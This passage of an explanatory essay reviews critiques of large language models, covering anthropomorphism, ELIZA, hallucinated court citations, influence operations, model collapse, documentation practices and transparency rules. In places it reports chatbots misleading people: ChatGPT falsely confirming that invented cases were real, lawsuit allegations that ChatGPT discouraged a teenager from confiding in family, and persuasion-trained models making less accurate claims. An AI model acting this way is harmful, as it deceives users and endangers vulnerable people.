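Her answer works for the part of the sentence about meaning. By Bender and Koller's definition, a system trained only on form has no access to meaning however well it performs, and the Stochastic Parrots paper itself allowed for models that do well on tests without understanding. But the claims that a program stitches together sequences it has seen and has no model of the world are about how it works, and they could be wrong. The Othello experiment and the work on commercial models give evidence against both. The description is also out of date, since developers no longer train the leading models on form alone.

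If the phrase makes no predictions, as this defence holds, it also cannot support an argument that a model will fail at something. Yet many people plainly hear it as a prediction of failure. When Aaronson titled a blog post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), readers who missed the irony scolded him for using a demeaning term about systems that had just proved it.

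## How fluent text misleads readers, by accident and by design

Whether or not a language model understands its own sentences, people read them as if somebody meant them. Bender and colleagues attribute this to the way people make sense of any sentence, which is by guessing what its author believes, wants and expects them to know already, even when the author is a stranger. Someone who sees a notice that a bridge is closed assumes that an official has checked the bridge and would have to answer for a false notice. Readers may assume the same when a model writes that a bridge is closed, though nobody has checked it. The researchers' central worry is therefore that synthetic text can enter a conversation "without any person or entity being accountable for it".

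Readers may infer a mind behind a text even when they know a program wrote it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this to seeing faces in clouds and call it "linguistic pareidolia". People make such inferences from very little. In a classic psychology experiment, people who watched triangles and circles move around a screen described a story of pursuit and escape.

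### ELIZA

The standard example is a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in *ELIZA* (1966), more than fifty years before GPT-3. It held typed conversations using a few simple rules. It scanned the user's sentence for keywords, split the sentence around the most important one and put a piece of it into a ready-made reply. For "It seems that you hate me", the rule (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words, split the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), put the third piece in place of the 3, and the program printed "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

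Weizenbaum had the program imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, so they supplied most of the program's apparent intelligence themselves. Weizenbaum found some of them very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He thought "a certain danger lurks there", because people were increasingly basing important decisions on what computers printed.

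The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever criticize the comparison of language models with ELIZA. They point out that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a modern chatbot, which suggests that the chatbot is doing something different. Freire and colleagues reply that a better imitation would also make an illusion last longer. Both explanations fit, so the persistence of the impression doesn't show which is right. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once, then pick the human. Participants picked GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to play a character, 73% of the time and ELIZA 23% of the time.

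### Whether readers can tell

Köbis and Mossink found in 2021 that people could not reliably detect poems written by GPT-2, according to *AI vs. Human* (2023). GPT-3's writing was even harder to recognise. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave 780 crowdworkers five passages each from stories, local news or recipes, some written by people and some by a model. Most passages were not much longer than 100 words. The crowdworkers judged correctly 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, about chance, when it was GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%.

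Readers mostly looked at the wrong things. They mentioned spelling, grammar and style nearly twice as often as content, although GPT-3's grammar was good and its mistakes were mainly of fact or logic. They also disagreed about whether features such as spelling errors suggested a person or a machine. The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 other people. The best, three practice passages with explanations, raised accuracy only to 55%.

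The crowdworkers earned $1.25 for the whole task, so they had little reason to read closely, and a model has less chance to contradict itself in a short passage. Practice seems to matter more than the study suggests. In 2025 Jenna Russell and colleagues tested five people who often used ChatGPT for writing, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Most readers, however, are not trying to identify the author.

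### Larger models and popular myths

A reader who mistakes a model for a person comes to little harm if the text is true. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether language models answer questions truthfully, and distinguished two causes of false answers. The first is that a model has not learned a task well enough. GPT-3, for example, gave 1241 × 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643, and a larger model should do better. The second is that training rewards a model for repeating myths that many people repeat. Lin and colleagues called these false answers imitative falsehoods, and expected larger models to produce more of them because they match the training text better.

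TruthfulQA (2021) tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, avoided false statements in 58% of its answers, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The 58% overstates how well the model did, because "no comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

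Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

The larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where evasion was impossible. This counts against the objection, suggested by the mirror example, that small models seemed truthful because they hardly answered the question. Lin and colleagues had thrown out some questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which put that model at a disadvantage. But GPT-Neo/J, which was not used in this selection, showed the same trend. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger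 models did better. These checks make imitation the most likely explanation for most of the decline.

Lin and colleagues correctly predicted that fine-tuning would help more than making models larger. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions after pre-training, but much better after training with human feedback. The 2021 trend was real, but it applied to models trained only to imitate text.

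TruthfulQA is now of little use for comparing leading models. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) points out that public tests like this one end up in training data, so a model can score well by recalling the answers. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the test's official answers are wrong or out of date. A model that avoids every well-known myth can also still invent facts when it writes at length.

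### Three cases before ChatGPT

In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. He had posted a photograph of himself leaning against a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police confirmed only that they had arrested a man by mistake on suspicion of incitement and then released him, according to Inquirer's *Mistranslated ‘good morning’ FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). The other details come from the newspaper *Haaretz*.

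Readers of Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) suggested several possible causes of the mistranslation. One was that the man's colloquial greeting differs by one letter from an Arabic word for "he will slaughter them". Bender and colleagues use the case to warn that translation errors could be even harder to notice in the output of larger models, which write whole fluent paragraphs. The arrest is weak evidence for that, since the translation was only two words long. It is better evidence that officials will act on a machine's output without asking anyone who could check it. The bulldozer in the man's photograph may also have contributed to the arrest, since attackers had used similar ones.

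In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that LaMDA, a chatbot the company was testing, had become sentient, meaning able to feel. He knew LaMDA was a program, but *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (Prater, 2022) quotes him as saying that he would otherwise have taken it for a young child. Google put him on leave, saying he had leaked confidential information and taken other actions such as trying to hire a lawyer for the chatbot. It dismissed him in July and called his claims "wholly unfounded", according to *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine* (Cabral, 2022).

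Nearly all the AI researchers who commented rejected Lemoine's claim. LaMDA had learned from human conversations, in which people often talk about their feelings. A model that imitates such conversations will talk about feelings whether or not it has any, so Lemoine's transcripts could not show that LaMDA had feelings.

Researchers disagreed about who was to blame for Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient. Kahn's *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (2022) describes an argument on Twitter between Bender and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI. Brundage called the affair "a wake-up call" about how easily people confuse intelligence with consciousness, but did not think that OpenAI's own statements had added to the confusion. Bender found this absurd because OpenAI advertised its progress towards human-like AI. OpenAI's chief scientist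 had tweeted that February that large models "may be slightly conscious", which supports her point, though Lemoine based his case on LaMDA's own replies. A later caption in Prater's *Google's AI chatbot* (2022) says that many other people have since become convinced that chatbots are conscious.

In November 2022 Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a model trained on text that included 48 million scientific papers. Meta advertised that the model could summarise research and write encyclopaedia articles. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, asked Galactica about their own fields and found that it used the right technical terms but confused the details of related methods. Another user got it to write a paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Snoswell and Burgess objected that an explanation is no use to the people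 who need it if only an expert can spot its errors.

Meta withdrew the Galactica demonstration after three days. Two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had the same weakness but became one of the fastest-growing services ever. Joelle Pineau, who ran AI research at Meta, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that Galactica invented less than other models, and that "the gap between the expectation, and where the research was, was too big". That gap plausibly explains the different receptions, since Meta had promised help with science, where a subtle error can ruin the result, while OpenAI had offered conversation and admitted in its announcement that ChatGPT made things up.

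### Answers instead of search results

Google and others had meanwhile proposed replacing lists of search results with a model's answers. Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, argued that users would lose more than they gained. Unlike a single answer, a list lets them see who published each page, compare pages that disagree, learn over time which publishers to trust, and come across something useful they hadn't thought to ask about.

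Bender gave an example in the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022). An automated answer sent a friend of hers to a medical helpline that served only people on certain health plans. After a long wait, the friend reached a nurse who could not help. A person would have asked about the plan first, and a page of links would have shown that there were several. Bender also told MIT Technology Review (2022) that it was "infantilizing" to think of finding information as asking an expert who just hands it over.

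Search companies have since built what she opposed, usually with links to sources beside the answer. The links let people check the answer, but few do, according to a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a link inside it on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than others, so the summary may not explain the whole difference, and many people who didn't click had presumably found what they wanted. But the figures support Shah and Bender's concern about verification.

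### Forecasts of automated propaganda

Nobody intended to deceive in any of these cases, but other researchers worried about people who would use language models to deceive on purpose. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 as an early attempt to limit deliberate misuse by giving others time to study the risks and prepare.

The delay did not keep the largest version from the public for long. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica. OpenAI released the original in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full version scored 6.91, barely above the 6.72 for a version half its size that was already public, so holding it back protected people from very little. The lack of strong evidence of misuse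 does not prove that the policy worked either, because GPT-2 may not have been good enough to interest propagandists.

In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of the Middlebury Institute showed that a short prompt could make GPT-3 write like a conspiracy theorist. Given a few questions and answers about the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, it also produced a confident biography of the group's leader that included a seat in parliament he never held. All their published examples came from the first or second attempt. Bender and colleagues feared that recruiters would fill message boards with such text to make newcomers feel surrounded by like-minded people. McGuffie and Newhouse showed that GPT-3 could write the messages, but did not test whether they would recruit anyone.

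Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University came closer to testing the effect on readers. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), they tried GPT-3 on six tasks used in disinformation campaigns, from rewording a message many times to stirring up hostility between groups. They concluded that the model worked best with a human operator who chose and edited its output. In one experiment, the share of American respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. The survey measured opinions immediately after reading. Because the researchers paid respondents to read the messages, it did not test whether the messages could attract attention.

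### What propagandists have done

OpenAI published its first report on covert influence campaigns in May 2024. Operators in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its tools to write comments, invent biographies for fake accounts and fix computer code, but Michigan Public (2024) reports that OpenAI found no significant audience for any of the campaigns. A year later, the company said it had disrupted ten malicious operations in three months, four of them probably Chinese, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). That October, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that operators were mostly adding AI to their existing routines rather than building new ones around it.

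OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes two more elaborate campaigns. Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The local staff they hired apparently did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the centre published seems to have been these employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, but also to create fake leaked documents.

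Some of these stories reached the public. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators boasted of a response from a member of the European Parliament, and that OpenAI found stories placed in established news outlets had reached more people than posts from fake accounts. Early forecasts concentrated on the cost of writing, but a propagandist who can write a million comments for nothing still has to get people to read and believe them. A respected newspaper offers readers, credibility, and someone who vouches for the words.

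Buchanan and colleagues were right that people and models would work together. OpenAI's reports give little support to the fear that the sheer volume of text would overwhelm public debate. But OpenAI can see only its own users, and it describes only the campaigns it caught. A competent operator could run a downloadable model on a private computer, and OpenAI would have no record of it.

Language models are also more persuasive than the campaigns' small audiences suggest. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Participants had agreed to a conversation, which a propagandist can't arrange, but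 hundreds of millions of people now choose to talk to chatbots every week.

### Models trained on their own output

Bender and colleagues also feared a feedback loop in which people post biased text generated by models, and developers collect it to train the next models, which learn the bias in a stronger form.

Most later research has examined a related danger, the loss of rare words and facts. Suppose a model produces a certain word once in every 1,000 words on average, and the next model learns from 1,000 words of that output. The chance that the word does not occur is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it is missing, neither the next model nor any model trained on that model's output can learn it. Real datasets are much larger, but they also contain much rarer words and facts.

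Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits of different colours. Keeping a tenth of the original data in each generation reduced the damage considerably.

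In the main experiment, each generation's text replaced the last, whereas on the web new text piles up beside the old. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out the difference for a simple statistical model that fits a line to data. If each generation's data replaces the previous data, every generation adds the same error, so after *n* generations the error is *n* times as large as at first. If the data accumulate, generation *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much, and

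1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The error therefore never exceeds 1.64 times its original size, however many generations follow. In their experiments with small language models, performance likewise declined when new data replaced the old and held steady when data accumulated.

Developers now deliberately train models on synthetic text that they have selected or checked, for instance by running model-written code. Models have kept improving, so a general collapse has not happened. The original worry about bias is harder to dismiss, because Sierra Wyllie and colleagues found in *Fairness Feedback Loops* (FAccT 2024) that repeated training on models' output could reduce both accuracy for minority groups and those groups' share of the data. But they mostly used image classifiers, so the result may not apply to large language models whose developers filter the text.

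### Invented court cases and other errors

Law provides the best record of people trusting false text, because judges check citations and publish what they find. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline and filed a brief citing cases it had made up. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. In June 2023 the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them. A public database of court decisions on AI-invented material, kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. It leaves out inventions that nobody noticed, so the total is unknown.

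Specialised products still make such errors, though fewer of them. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested AI research tools that two leading legal publishers sold to lawyers, and found false or unsupported claims in 17% to 33% of the answers. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 chatbot answers about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. Both studies tested particular products on particular dates, with questions the testers chose, so these rates don't show how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use.

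A model need not guess when it does not know, but the usual way of scoring tests encourages it to. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with any chance *p* of being right is worth *p* points and always beats silence. Researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2025 to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A guess is then worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

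which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a mistake costs three points, and guessing pays only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. They illustrated the problem with two of OpenAI's models on SimpleQA, a test made up of short and deliberately difficult factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
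| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it was wrong nearly three times as often. In January 2026, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* reported that even leading models struggled to answer most of SimpleQA's questions correctly. SimpleQA tests models without web search, which many chatbots now use.

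Air Canada's chatbot told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip, which contradicted the airline's policy. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. So a company can be held accountable for synthetic text, at least when it puts the text on its own website to advise customers.

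### Emotional reliance

Some people trust a chatbot as a companion rather than as a source of facts. ELIZA's users did this on a small scale. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that the same share had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, each figure is about 1.2 million people. These figures estimate how many people in distress use ChatGPT, but they don't measure whether it makes them better or worse.

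Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people, published in 2025. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence and less contact with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so heavy use may have caused the loneliness or resulted from it.

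The gravest claims come from lawsuits, and most are still allegations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. Megan Garcia had already sued another company, Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbot characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, ruling that they would be legally sufficient if true but not deciding whether they were. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

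## The remedies proposed: documentation, curation and lists of risks

Most of the early critics' remedies apply while a team is still deciding what text to collect and what to build with it, whereas a court can act only after someone has suffered harm. The remedies consist largely of having the team write things down. In 2018, researchers proposed three kinds of document for this, and at least one of the people who proposed each kind later co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper.

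### Data statements, datasheets and model cards

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, were concerned about developers using text from one group of people to build technology for another. They proposed that each dataset come with a data statement, which records the reasons for choosing the texts, the variety of language they are in, and who wrote and labelled them. This helps researchers judge whether a result will hold for other speakers. A data statement for comments used to train a toxicity filter, for example, would have to record whether the labellers knew African American English.

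*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a form of documentation for data of any kind. The idea came from electronics, where even a cheap capacitor comes with a sheet describing its test results and recommended uses. A dataset's datasheet answers more than fifty questions, arranged by the stages of the dataset's life from motivation to maintenance. It is meant both for people choosing a dataset and for its makers, who should read the questions before they collect any data. For that reason, Gebru and colleagues opposed filling in datasheets automatically. When they tried the questions on product teams at two technology companies, the teams tended to skip the legal and ethical ones if these were in a separate section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections.

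Mitchell, Gebru and seven colleagues proposed the equivalent for a finished model in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A model card has nine sections, including the model's intended uses and its results for different groups of people. Reporting results by group makes the method of Gender Shades a routine part of publishing a model. The paper includes example cards for a smile detector and a toxicity classifier. Developers can use the cards to compare models, and regulators can use them to decide what to ask. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) mentions a concern that the cards do less for people affected by a model's output, who may never learn that a card exists.

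The table is a much shortened datasheet for an invented dataset of pages from local newspapers and forums.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the team create it, and who paid? | To train a model that answers questions about local services. A newspaper group paid. |
| What does it contain? | 2 million English pages from 3,100 British and Irish websites. Forty newspapers supply 58% of the text. |
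| Is it representative of a larger set? | No. The crawler skipped sites with fewer than 50 incoming links, so small forums are missing. |
| Can a reader identify individuals? | Yes. About 1 in 200 sampled pages has a private phone number. |
| Did they consent? | No. The team notified the sites' owners but not the people who had posted. |
| What did the team remove? | 140,000 pages containing a word from a list of sexual terms. Of 500 that the team read, 110 gave health advice. The team kept the raw pages. |
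| What is it unsuitable for? | Medical questions and decisions about individuals. |
| Who maintains it? | Two employees, until June 2028. They delete pages on request but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. |

The answer about removed pages is probably the most useful. If the sample is typical, the word list removed about 31,000 pages of health advice, and the team can still put them back. But someone had to read 500 pages to find this out, and a reader has to trust the team's account. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains.

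### Documentation debt

Bender and colleagues say a project is in documentation debt if its dataset has no documentation and is too large for anyone to document afterwards. The C4 dataset, for example, has 365 million documents. A person who read one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,000 years to finish. Bender and colleagues are applying an idea from programming, where leaving code unexplained saves time at first but loses more of it later.

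"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" proposes budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting "only ... as much data as can be thoroughly documented within that budget". If a reader earns $15 an hour and spends a minute on each document, $1 million pays for 4 million documents, half as many as in GPT-2's training data. At that rate, reading the FineWeb dataset's 48.6 billion documents would cost about $12 billion.

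That calculation assumes that someone reads everything, which Bender and colleagues do not explicitly demand. Sampling takes far less work. With a random sample of 10,000 documents, a researcher can usually estimate a share of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, and Dodge and colleagues learned a great deal about C4 after Google had built it. Samples are much worse at finding rare material. Such a sample of GPT-2's data would include about five of the 4,000 documents that users had shared in a white supremacist forum, and would almost certainly miss a page with one person's home address. A team also can't recover some facts later, such as what it told the people whose posts it collected. So documentation debt is a serious problem for rare content and for a dataset's history, but less so for its general make-up.

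### Planning for failure

Bender and colleagues also recommended the pre-mortem, an exercise from business in which a team supposes that its project has already failed and works out why. A team planning a model like Galactica might suppose that the company has withdrawn it within a week of release, then list possible reasons. The exercise directs attention to the worst a system might do, whereas researchers usually report its average performance or their favourite examples.

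Bender and colleagues recommended value sensitive design, a set of methods that Batya Friedman helped to develop, for consulting the people a system affects, including those who never use it. A team building software that screens job applications would talk to applicants as well as recruiters, for instance through panels of people who have been through the process. Bender and colleagues wanted this done early, before researchers became too committed to an idea to change it. A general-purpose model affects almost everyone, so no team could consult on every use, but they argued that studying the likely uses would still reveal some of the risks.

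They raised watermarking only as a question: could developers build models so that others could detect the synthetic text? John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a practical method in 2023. Before each token, the program uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green tokens. In ordinary text of *T* tokens, about half should be green, with a standard deviation of √*T*/2. If *g* are green, the score is

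z = (*g* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2)

An unmarked 200-token passage should have about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. If a passage has 130, z is about 4.2, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages.

Paraphrasing can weaken a watermark, short factual answers leave little choice of words in which to embed one, and anyone running a downloadable model can leave it out. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid watermarks. Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported that year that OpenAI had held back a watermark for ChatGPT. In an OpenAI survey, nearly a third of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

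The EU now requires developers to mark synthetic text in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so there is little evidence yet of how well the marking works.

### The gains from scale

If researchers had read everything they collected, nobody could have trained GPT-3 in 2020 or the far more capable models that followed. Bender and colleagues thought researchers could improve captions for deaf people without larger models, though they doubted that automatic captions would ever be good enough to replace human ones. They also argued that most languages will never have terabytes of text, so researchers need methods that work with less.

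OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in September 2022, is hard to reconcile with that answer. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, and it transcribed accented and noisy speech much better than most earlier systems. But in 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested it on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder, and found that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had spoken. Nearly 40% of these invented phrases were harmful, for instance because they described violence. Whisper is only one system, but it suggests that web-scale data brought better transcription sooner than the critics' approach would have. Nobody has shown that smaller, well-documented datasets would have prevented the inventions.

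The strict form of the budget rule now looks too demanding. A weaker rule, that developers publish what they collected and how, would have demanded far less and is compatible with very large models. In 2025 a Swiss public consortium released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, fifty times as many as GPT-3. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the consortium released the data and training code along with the model. This is unusual, as none of the sixteen notable releases of downloadable models that Mozilla examined came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

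### Lists of risks

Companies and universities began to sort the warnings into lists. In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models*, which described 21 risks in six areas.

| Area | Risks | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | Worse performance for some languages and groups |
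| Information hazards | 3 | Leaks of private information |
| Misinformation | 3 | Harm from false medical or legal advice |
| Malicious uses | 4 | Cheaper disinformation |
| Human–computer interaction | 3 | Overreliance on a system that seems human |
| Automation, access and environment | 4 | Damage to creative workers' livelihoods |

That August, Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred others at Stanford had published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which introduced the term "foundation model" for a large model that others adapt to many purposes. Its more than 200 pages cover benefits as well as harms. One of the main risks it describes is homogenisation, meaning that every product built on a model can inherit the model's faults. Suppose three employers use unrelated screening programs, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the mistakes are independent,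 all three reject the same good applicant only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). If they use the same program in the same way, all three reject the same 10% of good applicants.

Putting a criticism on a list encourages researchers to state it precisely enough to test. They can measure leaks of private information by counting the training passages that a model reproduces, and unequal performance by comparing its error rates on the same questions in two dialects.

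Whether GPT-3 would make disinformation cheaper was a matter of opinion when guests of OpenAI and Stanford discussed the model in 2020, but this too can be measured. If a person takes time *r* to check each message the model writes, and a fraction *u* of the messages are usable, each usable message takes *r*/*u* of that person's time, ignoring the small cost of running the model. A propagandist who needs three minutes to write a message and half a minute to check one saves time by using the model if more than one in six of its messages are usable.

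Bender and colleagues point out that an auditor has to decide in advance which groups to test for, and that published audits mostly start from categories in American law, such as race and gender. An audit can therefore miss a group that matters in another country because nobody thought to include it. Standards also change, and people disagree about them. Men and women, for example, differ significantly in what they consider sexual harassment online, so any automatic test for it favours some people's standards over others'. On this view, a list of risks can make a political choice look like a technical one. This is a good argument against treating a passed test as proof that a model is safe, but not against testing, since the critics' best evidence came from tests like these.

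A list of risks may also direct effort towards the ones that are easiest to measure. A laboratory can quickly count the phone numbers a model leaks, but it can't find out from the model alone whether illustrators are losing work.

### BLOOM's training data

The most ambitious attempt to follow the critics' advice was BigScience's 2022 model, BLOOM. Angelina McMillan-Major, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, helped to build a catalogue of possible sources, and participants chose texts in languages they knew. The resulting 1.6-terabyte dataset, ROOTS, combined 498 smaller datasets in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience documented the sources and built a tool for searching the text.

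About 62% of ROOTS came from sources that people selected. The other 38% came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, so even a project with hundreds of volunteers and a commitment to curation used bulk web text. In a large comparison at Stanford, BLOOM did worse on English tasks than OPT, another model of its size. This is weak evidence against curation, because only about 30% of BLOOM's training text was English.

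A project could also document its data and leave other things undocumented. Fortune (2023) reports that a version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions came second in a 2023 ranking of ten companies' openness, with 53 points out of 100, but scored zero on disclosing risks.

### What companies disclose

The papers that proposed datasheets and model cards each had more than 2,000 citations by late 2025, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), and the model-hosting site Hugging Face has adopted model cards. But many of the cards are incomplete. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,000 of them and found that developers most often filled in the section on training and least often those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Its researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads rose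 moderately, so developers may themselves benefit from writing good cards.

Bommasani and colleagues started the ranking in which BLOOM did well, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023. It gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information the company discloses about its main model. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the index's highest score so far, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

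The drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change. Only nine of the 100 criteria stayed the same, some became stricter, and the list of companies changed. Six of the 13 companies did not submit a report, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves. But some companies became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing, energy and emissions behind its model, but in 2025 it did not, even though its overall score was among the highest.

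Companies were least open about the subjects the early critics had concentrated on. They averaged 9.2 out of 34 points for openness about data, labour, computing and other inputs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each got three or fewer, and Mistral and Midjourney got none. Companies more often published tests of their models' abilities and risks than information about how people used the models and what effects this had. This fits the worry that lists favour what a laboratory can measure.

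### What the law requires and what companies publish

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission supplies a template, which Slaughter and May's *Just in time* describes as a minimum. By the day a new model goes on sale, its developer must post the summary on its own website and everywhere it distributes the model.

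For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce this, and few companies complied. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had found only five summaries in what they call an exhaustive search (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). In March an EU official said that larger companies in particular had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026).

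Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which Abeba Birhane founded, had found 39 summaries and believed that 20 more were missing. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later counted 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The timing suggests that the threat of fines prompted more summaries than the duty to publish them, although new models kept appearing and the lab may have become better at finding summaries.

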